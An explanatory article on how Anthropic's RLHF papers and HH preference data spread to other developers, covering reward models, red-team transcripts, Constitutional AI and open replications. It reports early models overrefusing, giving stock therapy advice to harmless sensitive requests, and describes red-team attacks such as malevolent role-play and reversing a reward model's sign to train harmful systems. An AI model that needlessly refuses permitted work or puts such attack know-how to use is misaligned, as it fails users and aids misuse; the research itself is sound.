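# How Anthropic's assistant-training papers and preference data spread to other AI developers

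## Preference data and what a published training recipe contains

Preference data are records of people's choices between two answers to the same request. AI developers use them to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that responds to requests. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published detailed papers on training a helpful and harmless assistant. It also released human preference data it had trained on, which circulates as hh-rlhf (the HH dataset). Open-source groups, universities and rival companies then used the data, the methods or both.

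People disagree about whether this openness did more good than harm. It let outsiders reproduce the work and look for faults in it, but it may also have helped competitors build capable assistants sooner. Comparing the two requires some knowledge of how the training works and what a developer shares when it publishes.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text, so it may not answer when asked a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. The model's parameters contain the name of the French capital, but its training hasn't made an answer the normal thing to follow a question.

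Developers usually begin by collecting requests paired with good answers and training the model further on them. The prediction objective is the same as before, except that only the words of the answers count toward it. According to Lambert, this stage used roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard. Some developers have skipped this stage. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the main Anthropic paper on the subject, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) instead used context distillation, which trains the model to respond as it would if a few sample dialogues always came at the start of the conversation.

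Good examples take time and skill to write, and people can often recognize a better answer that they could not easily describe or produce. So the next stage uses comparisons. Anthropic's paid workers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. The worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. Each choice produces a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response the person judged better.

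In an example from Lambert, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One response tells them to practice, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says that panic is a normal reaction and suggests one quick run-through and a good rest. Neither response is false, and most of the advice is the same. A worker who picks the second expresses a view about tone that would be hard to write down as a rule. The label is also purely relative, since the worker would have had to pick one even if both were bad.

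### The reward model

A pile of choices is not yet something a training algorithm can maximize. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. (Anthropic's papers use the term "preference model".) It is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, for a prompt and a response. For each preference pair the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

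loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applied to the difference between two responses' scores, it gives the predicted probability that people prefer the first response. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise.

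If the reward model scores the warm response to the panicking presenter 1.2 and the blunt one 0.2, the gap is 1.0. Since σ(1.0) is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the warm response. If the worker chose the warm response, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the worker had chosen the blunt one, the loss would have been −log 0.27, or about 1.31, and training would have adjusted the scores much more strongly, pushing them toward each other. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69 whichever response the worker chose. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same result, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

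Bai and colleagues tested whether such percentages were accurate on comparisons the reward model had not seen in training. The percentages were very accurate for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, but a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly underconfident.

But these models predict the choices of particular workers under particular instructions, and those choices are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers only about 63% of the time. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI trained and monitored its labelers closely. Its researchers agreed with those labelers 77% of the time and with one another 73% of the time.

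### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

In the final stage the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

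Here x is a prompt and y is the model's response to it. π is the model in training, or more exactly the probabilities it gives to all possible responses, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average score over many prompts and responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses the model now writes, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. If a response has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points of reward.

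Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for penalizing drift. The penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason is important because a reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, and a model that can write anything will eventually produce text that scores well but that nobody wants.

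They tested this by training a series of models under weaker and weaker penalties and asking labelers to rate the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse while the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually, the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain-language account of the work, gives an example of an over-optimized summary. A 28-year-old man had asked on Reddit whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, and the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

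The right size for the penalty is less settled. Bai and colleagues set β at 0.001 and reported that the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically deducted less than 0.1 points. Under the sigmoid function, a gap of 0.1 moves a prediction from 50% to about 52.5%. They wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Most implementations still included it in 2026, according to Lambert.

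### Five things a developer can release

When people say that a company "published its method", they may mean that it released a paper, the preference data, the code, the model weights, or the written rules for how the model should behave. Each gives outsiders something the others do not.

A paper records why the developer made each choice, what failed, and which parts hardly mattered, as with Anthropic's remark about the penalty. A laboratory with its own computers and paid workers can use the paper to apply the method to a new task without seeing the original data, but a group with neither gets little more than an explanation.

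Published preference data let outsiders see which response won each comparison, look for mislabeled pairs, train a different reward model on the same choices, or test a new algorithm against an old one on equal terms. (Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model.) The data also save other developers the expense of collecting their own. Lambert puts a fairly small contract for human comparisons at about $500,000, and reports that as of 2026 no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. But comparisons work best for training when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, so a set that one company collected on its own models is usually less useful to another.

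Code specifies details that a paper's prose leaves vague, such as where in a response the reward model's score is taken. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an outside reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, lists more than 20 such details that its authors considered key. Which code a developer releases also matters, because code for running a finished model is of limited help in training a new one.

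Weights are the trained parameters. With them, an outsider can run the model on any prompt, measure how it behaves, and train it further without paying to repeat the earlier training. Outsiders can learn very little from the weights about how the model came to behave as it does, because nobody can recover the workers' choices from them. Weights can also be awkward to build on. Lambert advises those who want to change how readily a model refuses requests to start from the base model, since heavy preference training is hard to undo.

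Written behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describe how the developer wanted the model to behave. If an assistant refuses a harmless request, an outsider can use the rules to judge whether the developer intended the refusal or the training went wrong. Data and code do not reveal this directly. Lambert cautions that the rules do not show how much effort the developer put into making the model follow them.

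### The precedent: OpenAI's summarization comparisons

OpenAI released data of this kind before Anthropic did. Its 2020 project took Reddit posts that included the posters' own short summaries and filtered them down to 123,169. About 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model and then a summarizer on the results. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the advantage of training on feedback came from labelers' preference for longer summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter version, correcting for length reduced the preference for the model's summaries from about 70% to 65%.

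Along with the paper, OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons, its evaluation ratings, the 1.3-billion-parameter models and code for running them. The project's repository, OpenAI's *summarize-from-feedback* (2020), had 148 forks (copies other programmers make to work from) by April 2025, though forking takes one click, so the count reflects interest more than use. The data were the expensive part to replace. Collecting them took thousands of hours of labelers' time, while the reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days).

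The 2024 reproduction used a training pipeline written from scratch to train Pythia models, a family of open base models, on the same summarization task. The versions with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released model. Both were more than twice as large as that model, and the comparison used GPT-3.5 instead of human judges, which weakens this result. The comparison with the original model was possible only because OpenAI had released its weights.

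Stiennon and colleagues also warned in their published paper that their techniques make it easier for malicious actors to train harmful models, such as ones that are better at manipulating people's beliefs, and they saw few obvious solutions.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues followed the training approach of the 2020 paper, including the penalty for drift. They also trained a reward model on the released summarization comparisons and assistant data together, and found that combining them did not make it worse at either task.

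It is hard to say how much of this depended on publication. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an author of both papers, and two other Anthropic authors, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, are acknowledged in the OpenAI one. All three would presumably have known the method anyway. Publication mattered more for the comparisons, because people who change employers can't take the old employer's data with them. Bai and colleagues singled out the data for credit, writing that their work had benefited from public datasets such as the summarization comparisons and that they hoped releasing such datasets would become standard practice.

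## What Anthropic published in 2021 and 2022, and why

Between December 2021 and December 2022, Anthropic published four papers on training an assistant, each with accompanying material online. The first came with a long prompt and a small set of test questions, the second with the preference pairs of the HH dataset, the third with transcripts of people attacking the company's models, and the fourth with the written principles behind Constitutional AI, a method in which a model does part of the labelling itself.

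### The prompted assistant of December 2021

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They complained that most earlier alignment research was speculative or dealt with very specialized systems. Capable general-purpose models now existed, so they thought researchers should try to train a real assistant and see what went wrong. They thought even repeated failure would be useful, because it would support more caution about building and deploying larger models. Because this research involved building a good assistant, a full account of it was also, to some extent, a guide to building one.

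Anthropic's first assistant needed almost no training. Two researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and placed them before the user's message. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour.

A prompt that long takes up space and computing time in every conversation. The authors therefore trained its effect into the model by context distillation, which minimizes

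loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model with the prompt in its context, and p_θ is the new model without it. The paper's example of how this differs from ordinary training is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next. A model merely trained on the list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it will continue the pattern if someone begins counting. A model trained by context distillation still predicts 64 without the list. Workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time, so little was lost in distillation.

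Two other results affected what data Anthropic would collect next. Training on comparisons worked much better than imitating good examples when quality comes in degrees, as it does with summaries, but it made little difference when an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. A reward model also needed fewer paid comparisons if it first trained on public ones, which Anthropic made from votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and from Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. For large models the benefit was considerable with 500 paid comparisons and smaller with 5,000. The public comparisons were free, so this method could help anyone with a small budget.

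Anthropic shared the prompt, its instructions to workers and about 200 test comparisons. Another group with access to a large base model could have reproduced the prompted assistant immediately.

### The HH dataset

In April 2022 Bai and colleagues moved from prompting to RLHF, which required people to choose between model responses. Workers held two kinds of conversation with Anthropic's models. In one, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to get the model to use toxic language or help with something like a bank robbery, and they picked the more harmful response. The comparisons fall into three parts.

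| Part | What wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt distilled into it | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model choosing among its responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, retrained roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

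The dataset contains 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons, so the set represents roughly 40,000 conversations. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses (most often 16 here), a reward model scores them, and the worker sees only the best.

Anthropic collected the later parts because a reward model trained mostly on mediocre responses is bad at telling good responses from very good ones. Even the final reward model, trained on all the data, picked the response workers had chosen 74% of the time in the base part, 70% in the rejection-sampling part and 67% in the online part. As the responses improved, they became harder to tell apart.

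Nearly all of the responses came from 52-billion-parameter models, but Bai and colleagues found that models more than fifty times smaller could still learn from them. The smaller models were from the same family as the large ones, so the result does not show how well the data would work for another company's model.

Anthropic put the helpfulness comparisons online at once and promised the harmlessness comparisons for later.

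### The people who labelled it

Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the rest from the freelancing site Upwork. Early on, the 20 or so most prolific workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read their conversations, kept those whose writing was varied and sophisticated, and ended up with about 30 workers who received regular work and talked with the researchers daily on Slack.

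Nobody screened these workers for how well they chose between responses. The researchers assumed that people who wrote interesting conversations would also judge responses well, and they let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The workers were told that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred responses containing broken web addresses.

This helps to explain the 63% agreement between researchers and workers, which Bai and colleagues called poor (chance would give 50%). They had accepted this risk because they expected a large, varied dataset to be worth about as much as a smaller one with carefully checked labels. The figure also comes from only about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were unrepresentative because their reward models did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

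The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned from the workers' choices. This is probably because one careless choice has little influence on a model trained on many thousands. If so, the noise is a smaller problem for training than for anyone who reads individual pairs to learn which response is better.

### Why red-teamers picked the worse response

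To collect data for a harmless assistant, Anthropic had workers pick the more harmful of two responses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the task in more detail and gives two reasons for it. Showing two responses at each turn gave workers twice as many chances to find harmful behaviour. It also produced pairs in which one response was labelled more harmful, which Anthropic could use to train a reward model to give that response the lower score. Bai and colleagues add a practical reason. Early versions of the task confused some workers by asking them to provoke bad behaviour while choosing the least harmful response.

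Because each conversation continued from whichever response the worker picked, the helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while the red-teaming conversations got worse. After the first turn, the red-teaming data showed what a model should avoid but contained hardly any examples of a thoughtful response to someone with bad intentions.

A model can also easily score well on harmlessness by flatly refusing requests. Some early RLHF models learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that acted more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly remedied the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

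The helpfulness and harmlessness data also conflict. A reward model trained on only one did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because responses that comply with a request tend to be ranked higher in the helpfulness data and lower in the harmlessness data. Larger reward models handled a mixture of the two better. Anthropic advised other developers to avoid its own mistake by having workers choose the better response in both tasks.

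### What a rival could copy

The April paper describes the procedure in enough detail for a well-equipped laboratory to attempt it. The main settings were:

- Reward model: first the public comparisons, at a tenth of the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) used for the base model, then the human comparisons at a hundredth of it. One pass through the data at each stage, to limit overfitting.
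- Reinforcement learning: the algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), also at a hundredth of the base model's learning rate, with responses of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) in most runs.
- Prompts: 137,000 from the workers' conversations and 369,000 that a language model wrote after seeing about ten good examples.

Bai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was about equally efficient on prompts written by workers and on machine-written ones, so another developer did not need half a million human requests.

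They also gave evidence on which parts of the procedure were worth the trouble. To test weekly retraining, they trained one model with about 44,000 comparisons from the base part, and another with the same number drawn equally from all three parts. Everything else was the same, and workers clearly preferred the second model. A developer deciding how to spend its money could also use their formula for the accuracy of a reward model trained on helpfulness data:

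accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. Going by the two coefficients, doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the size of the model. The authors warn that other kinds of comparison, such as OpenAI's summarization data, did not follow so neat a pattern.

For much of the training, the gain in reward was also roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. The paper explains this by considering a small change to the model, of size δ. Reward should grow in proportion to δ, since the starting model hasn't yet been optimized for reward. The divergence starts at its minimum of zero, so it grows with δ². The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL, and doubling it takes four times the divergence.

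The lines for models of different sizes also looked roughly parallel. If they are, a developer could run reinforcement learning on a small model and use the results to estimate how a large one would turn out, before paying for the large run. Anthropic offered this as a conjecture.

Anthropic did not release the models or their training code. It also withheld the harmlessness classifier, the reward model that scored how harmful a response was, although it later published that model's scores for every red-team transcript. A competitor with the paper and the data would still have had a good deal of engineering to do, because some of the know-how was missing too. Bai and colleagues wrote that stable training depends on many tricks that people find only by experiment, and that they had little experience of reinforcement learning on large models. They never got reinforcement learning to run stably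 on their 3-billion-parameter coding model.

### The alignment tax and the alignment bonus

Researchers had worried that making a model safer would make it less capable, a loss they call the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues had seen a hint of the opposite in their larger models. Their long prompt made small models worse at writing Python but made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better.

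Bai and colleagues tested how RLHF affected models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading. When the models got no worked examples (a "zero-shot" test), RLHF lowered the small models' scores, but it raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on every test except one of trivia. The researchers called this improvement an "alignment bonus". When the questions came with worked examples, the large models did about as well as before RLHF. The researchers noted that the comparisons used for training came from 52-billion-parameter models, which may have put the small models at a disadvantage.

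RLHF also raised the large models' scores on programming problems, although the workers' conversations contained very little code. But a base coding model with a suitable prompt did slightly better still. This result and the lack of improvement when worked examples were present suggest that training mostly made existing abilities easier to use rather than adding new ones. Users may not care about the difference, since few of them write worked examples into their questions.

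Anthropic also hired professional writers to compose ideal assistant responses. Workers preferred the final model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time. Anthropic advised caution about this result too, describing many of the writers' questions as "softballs".

The authors saw these results as an argument for safety, because the results left developers with little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. A company with no interest in safety could conclude from the same results that alignment training makes a better product. The later charge against Anthropic's openness depends on that second reading. It concerns a capability externality, researchers' term for an increase in what AI systems can do that results from work meant to make them safer.

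### The red-team transcripts

In August 2022 Anthropic released 38,961 transcripts of workers' attacks on its models. They are separate from the preference pairs, although the harmlessness comparisons came from the same kind of session. Each record contains the conversation, the worker's description of the attack plan, a rating from 0 to 4 of how well the attack worked, and the model's type and size. A sample of 1,000 also has topic tags, such as hate speech or violence.

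Ganguli and colleagues used 324 workers, about 50 of whom produced about 80% of the attacks. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Paying by the set encouraged shortcuts, and some workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for one group after another.

Testers attacked models of three sizes, each prepared in four ways: with a single example conversation, the long prompt, rejection sampling or RLHF. Only the RLHF models were harder to attack at larger sizes. The rejection sampling models were the most resistant at every size, but the authors thought this was partly because those models tended to avoid answering. The long prompt, which had looked effective in the December 2021 tests, made little difference against deliberate attacks.

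It isn't always clear what counts as a successful attack. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among all four raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. Anthropic's staff had also found that they could get offensive output by asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, but the workers' transcripts don't include that kind of attack.

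### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., December 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments. People wrote 16 principles for each of the method's two stages, and the model applied them.

The first stage starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which will therefore assist with almost anything. In the paper's example, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its response, and it answers that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. Next they ask it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and it produces a short warning against the idea. They repeat this four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and then train a base model on the revised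 responses. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses.

The second stage resembles RLHF. The newly trained model writes two responses to a harmful prompt, and another model sees them as options A and B, together with a question such as which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities it assigns to the two options become the label. If it gives A a probability p, the natural form of the reward model's loss is

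loss = −p log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) log σ(r_B − r_A).

When p is 0.8, the loss is smallest when A scores about 1.4 points higher than B. With an all-or-nothing label, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the scores grew, and Anthropic found that such labels gave much worse results. The researchers mixed 182,831 of these machine-made comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and ran reinforcement learning as before.

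Workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than the RLHF models, and it almost never dodged a question. Too much training made it preachy, with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The comparison with human labels was also not quite fair, because Anthropic now told workers to prefer a response that explained its objection over one that avoided the subject, while the RLHF model had learned from older human choices that rewarded avoidance. So the result does not establish that a model's labels are better than people's when both follow the same instructions.

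Competitors could in some ways copy this method more easily than the other three. Anthropic published the principles, the example prompts and a selection of responses. In April and August, it had already released human-written red-team prompts and a large set of helpfulness comparisons. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that their method makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, including creators who want something "pernicious". They thought the first stage might be particularly accessible because it needs no reinforcement learning.

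### The argument for releasing the data

In a section of the April paper called "Alignment Data as a Public Good", Bai and colleagues argue that the field can deal with failures of advanced systems only if many researchers understand those systems and can test one another's results. They write that this will be almost impossible if each organization keeps what it knows to itself, and that sharing data is the easiest place to start.

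Anthropic's researchers were also uneasy about who decides how an assistant should behave. Private companies made these decisions out of public view, and Anthropic had in effect left them to its workers' common sense. The researchers suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could compile a set of preferences for everyone to use. Outsiders had found compiling such data difficult because nobody had made clear what form it should take, and a published example would help.

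Their last concern was competition. A company may say it cannot share its preference data because the data come from customers' private conversations. The authors took this problem seriously but still wanted companies to contribute to a "safety commons" by keeping alignment datasets separate from commercial ones. They thought AI as a whole could become less safe if alignment became part of a company's moat (its lasting advantage over competitors).

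OpenAI had just described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (March 2022), but did not release the preference data. OpenAI also presented RLHF as alignment research, calling it a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems. For the tasks its customers wanted done, it considered investing in alignment more cost-effective than training larger models. Both companies thought the technique was useful for safety and business, but only Anthropic released its data. Bai and colleagues regretted that releasing such data did not seem to be standard practice, "as evidenced by some recent work", but did not say whose work they meant.

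Anthropic's researchers could run OpenAI's published InstructGPT prompts through their own model and print the two models' responses side by side. But OpenAI had not released the InstructGPT comparisons, so they could not train a reward model on them the way they had with OpenAI's 2020 summarization data. Other developers could now read both companies' accounts of the method and download Anthropic's data.

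Bai and colleagues accepted that language models can do harm, but wrote that "no such argument can be made for alignment data". The next section of their paper undermines this claim by warning that anyone who can optimize for "harmless" can "flip the sign" and get a harmful system. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), swapping the two responses in every pair produces a reward model with all its scores reversed, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to give the responses people liked least. The paper cites a case where this happened by accident, when a bug reversed the sign while researchers were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the result was fluent text with a negative tone. In the harmlessness data, workers had originally chosen the worse response, so swapping the pairs would restore their choices.

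A malicious developer may not need to go to that trouble. Bai and colleagues also found that models trained only to be helpful were easier to use for harmful ends, so the helpfulness comparisons, which Anthropic released first and which look innocuous, can also aid misuse. The claim is therefore wrong as they stated it. A weaker version is more plausible: the data adds only a little to the harm someone can do if they already have a capable base model and the skill to train it.

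By August 2022, Anthropic's researchers had stopped making the strong claim. In an appendix on whether to release the red-team transcripts, Ganguli and colleagues first warn that people could use them to train harmful models. Their example is GPT-4chan, a model that an independent researcher had trained that June on posts from a notoriously racist message board. But that case suggests that people who want a hateful model can find plenty of material without Anthropic's help. The appendix also mentions bad publicity from cherry-picked examples, distress to readers, personal information that the researchers' filter might have missed, and weaknesses in deployed systems that attackers might learn about.

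Anthropic's researchers saw several advantages in releasing the transcripts. Safety researchers could use them in many ways, such as building filters for harmful text, and an earlier public collection of about 5,000 conversations with much smaller models had been successful. The transcripts were also expensive to produce. The workers alone cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing brought the total to at least $600,000. Few outsiders could afford that, so the researchers considered the release a public good, in keeping with Anthropic's legal status as a public benefit corporation.

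They had consulted academics and people from three companies deploying language models, who generally favoured release. Even so, they felt they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum for discussing it.

Neither list mentions that the data could help competitors build better assistants. The omission may be reasonable for the transcripts, which mostly show models being attacked. The concern about competitors applies much more to the helpfulness comparisons, but the April paper has no similar list for those. A large company could have paid its own workers to make such comparisons, so the release made the most difference to groups that could not afford to.

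## Open replications and direct preference optimization, 2022 to 2023

The earliest firmly dated uses of the HH dataset are from February 2023, ten months after Anthropic put the first comparisons online and about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Over the following months, volunteers, universities and companies trained reward models on the data, trained assistants on it directly, or both. Those that ran the whole RLHF procedure mostly followed OpenAI's description of it and took only the data from Anthropic.

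### Reward models

One of the first was *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), uploaded on 1 February by OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that was building an open chatbot. The model was trained on four collections, including HH. The accuracy figures in OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* give an idea of what HH added. On pairs kept out of training, the new model agreed with Anthropic's workers 69% of the time. An earlier version, trained on only the other three collections, agreed 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The earlier version was slightly better at judging summaries, so skill at comparing summaries evidently does not carry over to conversations.

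HH needed preparation before a training program could use it, and several people published prepared copies. Alex Havrilla, the first author of the paper on trlX (an open-source library for RLHF), uploaded some under the account name Dahoas. Google Dataset Search lists one of these from April 2023. It also lists a copy by Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most open models, that contains only the first message of each conversation. Another of Havrilla's copies holds pairs for training a reward model after supervised training, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "rm-static"*. Such copies make the dataset's spread harder to trace, because a project can train on "rm-static" without naming Anthropic anywhere in its code.

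*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's RLHF software, which included a single script that takes a base model through supervised training, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, closely following OpenAI's InstructGPT. One user posted a model called *OPT-1.3b RLHFed by DeepSpeed-Chat* with a copy of the script. The copy loads two of Havrilla's copies of HH and two other collections, and splits the combined data 20/40/40, evidently among the three stages. If so, HH helped train both the assistant and its reward model.

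Microsoft's script turned a 13-billion-parameter base model into a chatbot in 13.6 hours on one machine with eight A100s, then Nvidia's standard data-centre GPU. Training the reward model took only 15 minutes of that, because it had just 350 million parameters. The reinforcement learning alone took nine hours on A100s with twice the memory and cost about $290 in rented computing, for one pass through a particular set of prompts.

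Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, used HH only to train the reward model for its chatbot StableVicuna. It described StableVicuna as the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF and wrote that most open models skipped RLHF because of its complexity. HH supplied 160,800 of the reward model's roughly 517,000 comparisons, a Stanford collection of people's preferences among answers to questions supplied about 349,000, and OpenAssistant's volunteers contributed the rest. Stability AI started from Vicuna, an existing chatbot, and gave it further supervised training, largely on text that OpenAI's models had written.

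HH is partly a harmlessness dataset, so one might expect StableVicuna to be safer for it. Nobody had checked. The model card, CarperAI's *StableVicuna-13B*, admits that the developers had not studied how their training data affected the model's behaviour or toxicity. (CarperAI is the research group that made trlX.)

### Assistants trained directly on the responses

In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley used both responses in each pair without a reward model. They put a marker before each response, such as "a helpful answer" for the one the worker had chosen and "an unhelpful answer" for the other, and trained Meta's LLaMA base model to predict the responses in the ordinary way. In use, they always gave the model the positive marker, so that it would produce the kind of response that had followed that marker in training. The run took six hours on eight A100s and typically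 cost less than $100.

Geng and colleagues wrote that HH provided "both capabilities and additional safety protections", a combination that worries critics of Anthropic's openness. But their experiment suggests that the gain in capability was small. They trained one version of Koala only on ChatGPT's responses and some human answers, and another on the same material plus about 355,000 examples from public datasets. HH was the largest of these datasets, with about 160,000 examples. About 100 workers on Mechanical Turk compared the two versions, and the one with the extra data did slightly worse, though Geng and colleagues thought the difference might not be significant. The experiment didn't test HH separately from the other public data. The raters judged quality and correctness, so the result doesn't show whether HH made Koala safer.

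MosaicML, which Databricks later bought, used HH for a different reason, which was to build an assistant that businesses could use freely. Many open chatbots of the time depended on LLaMA, whose licence did not allow commercial use, or on text from OpenAI's models, which was subject to OpenAI's terms. Dolly, a set of about 15,000 requests and responses from Databricks, had no such restrictions but was small. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* explains that adding part of HH quadrupled the data while keeping a licence that allowed commercial use. According to MosaicML's *Dataset Card for "dolly_hhrlhf"*, 44,496 of the 59,310 training examples came from HH.

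The company trained MPT-7B-Instruct on this mixture and MPT-7B-Chat on HH and four other datasets. The *MPT* entry in the OSAI Index, a catalogue of open models, lists the Dolly mixture again for the larger MPT-30B-Instruct. In all three cases the company trained the assistant directly on HH through supervised training, which needs only one response per request. This ignores HH's most unusual feature, the record of which response workers rejected. It also treats the chosen response as a good example, when a worker may have picked it only because the alternative was worse.

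### One replication, step by step

On 22 February 2023, CarperAI (2023) announced a worked example of RLHF on HH with a new version of trlX. trlX's *Examples* page describes the task as following Anthropic's paper and assumes one machine with eight A100s, one of which runs only the reward model. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) later reported the full procedure in *trlX* for four model sizes, from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. They used only the helpfulness comparisons from the base and rejection-sampling parts of HH.

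Anthropic distributes each comparison as two complete conversations that are identical up to the last response. To use the data, a program first splits both at that point into a shared prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A similar script from NVIDIA writes the comparisons to one file for the reward model and the prompts to another.

The next step was supervised training on the chosen responses, for one pass through the data. Anthropic had skipped this stage, so the replication is closer to OpenAI's procedure in this respect. As usual, only the words of the response counted toward the loss. Havrilla and colleagues found that training on whole dialogues lowered the model's scores on standard tests more than training on responses alone.

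In the third step, they trained a reward model on the pairs with the usual loss. Starting from the supervised model raised its accuracy by up to two percentage points, and every 10,000 additional comparisons added about 1.8 points. The best model had 6 billion parameters and picked the workers' choice 72% of the time, about as well as Anthropic's own final reward model had done on the same two parts.

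The final stage was reinforcement learning with PPO. The researchers had about 200,000 prompts, some from HH and some generated with an OpenAI model. They ran 9,000 steps of 128 responses each, with the KL penalty β set to 0.005.

Most of the trouble comes in this last step. With small batches, PPO's estimates of how to change the model become unreliable. If training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, the model overfits to the reward model, so the researchers had to stop runs early. They also had to rescale the rewards during training. Starting PPO from a base model, without the supervised stage, worked only for the two largest models. PPO also needs a lot of memory, because a computer must hold the model in training, the frozen copy and the reward model at once. Generating the responses can take ten times as long as training on them.

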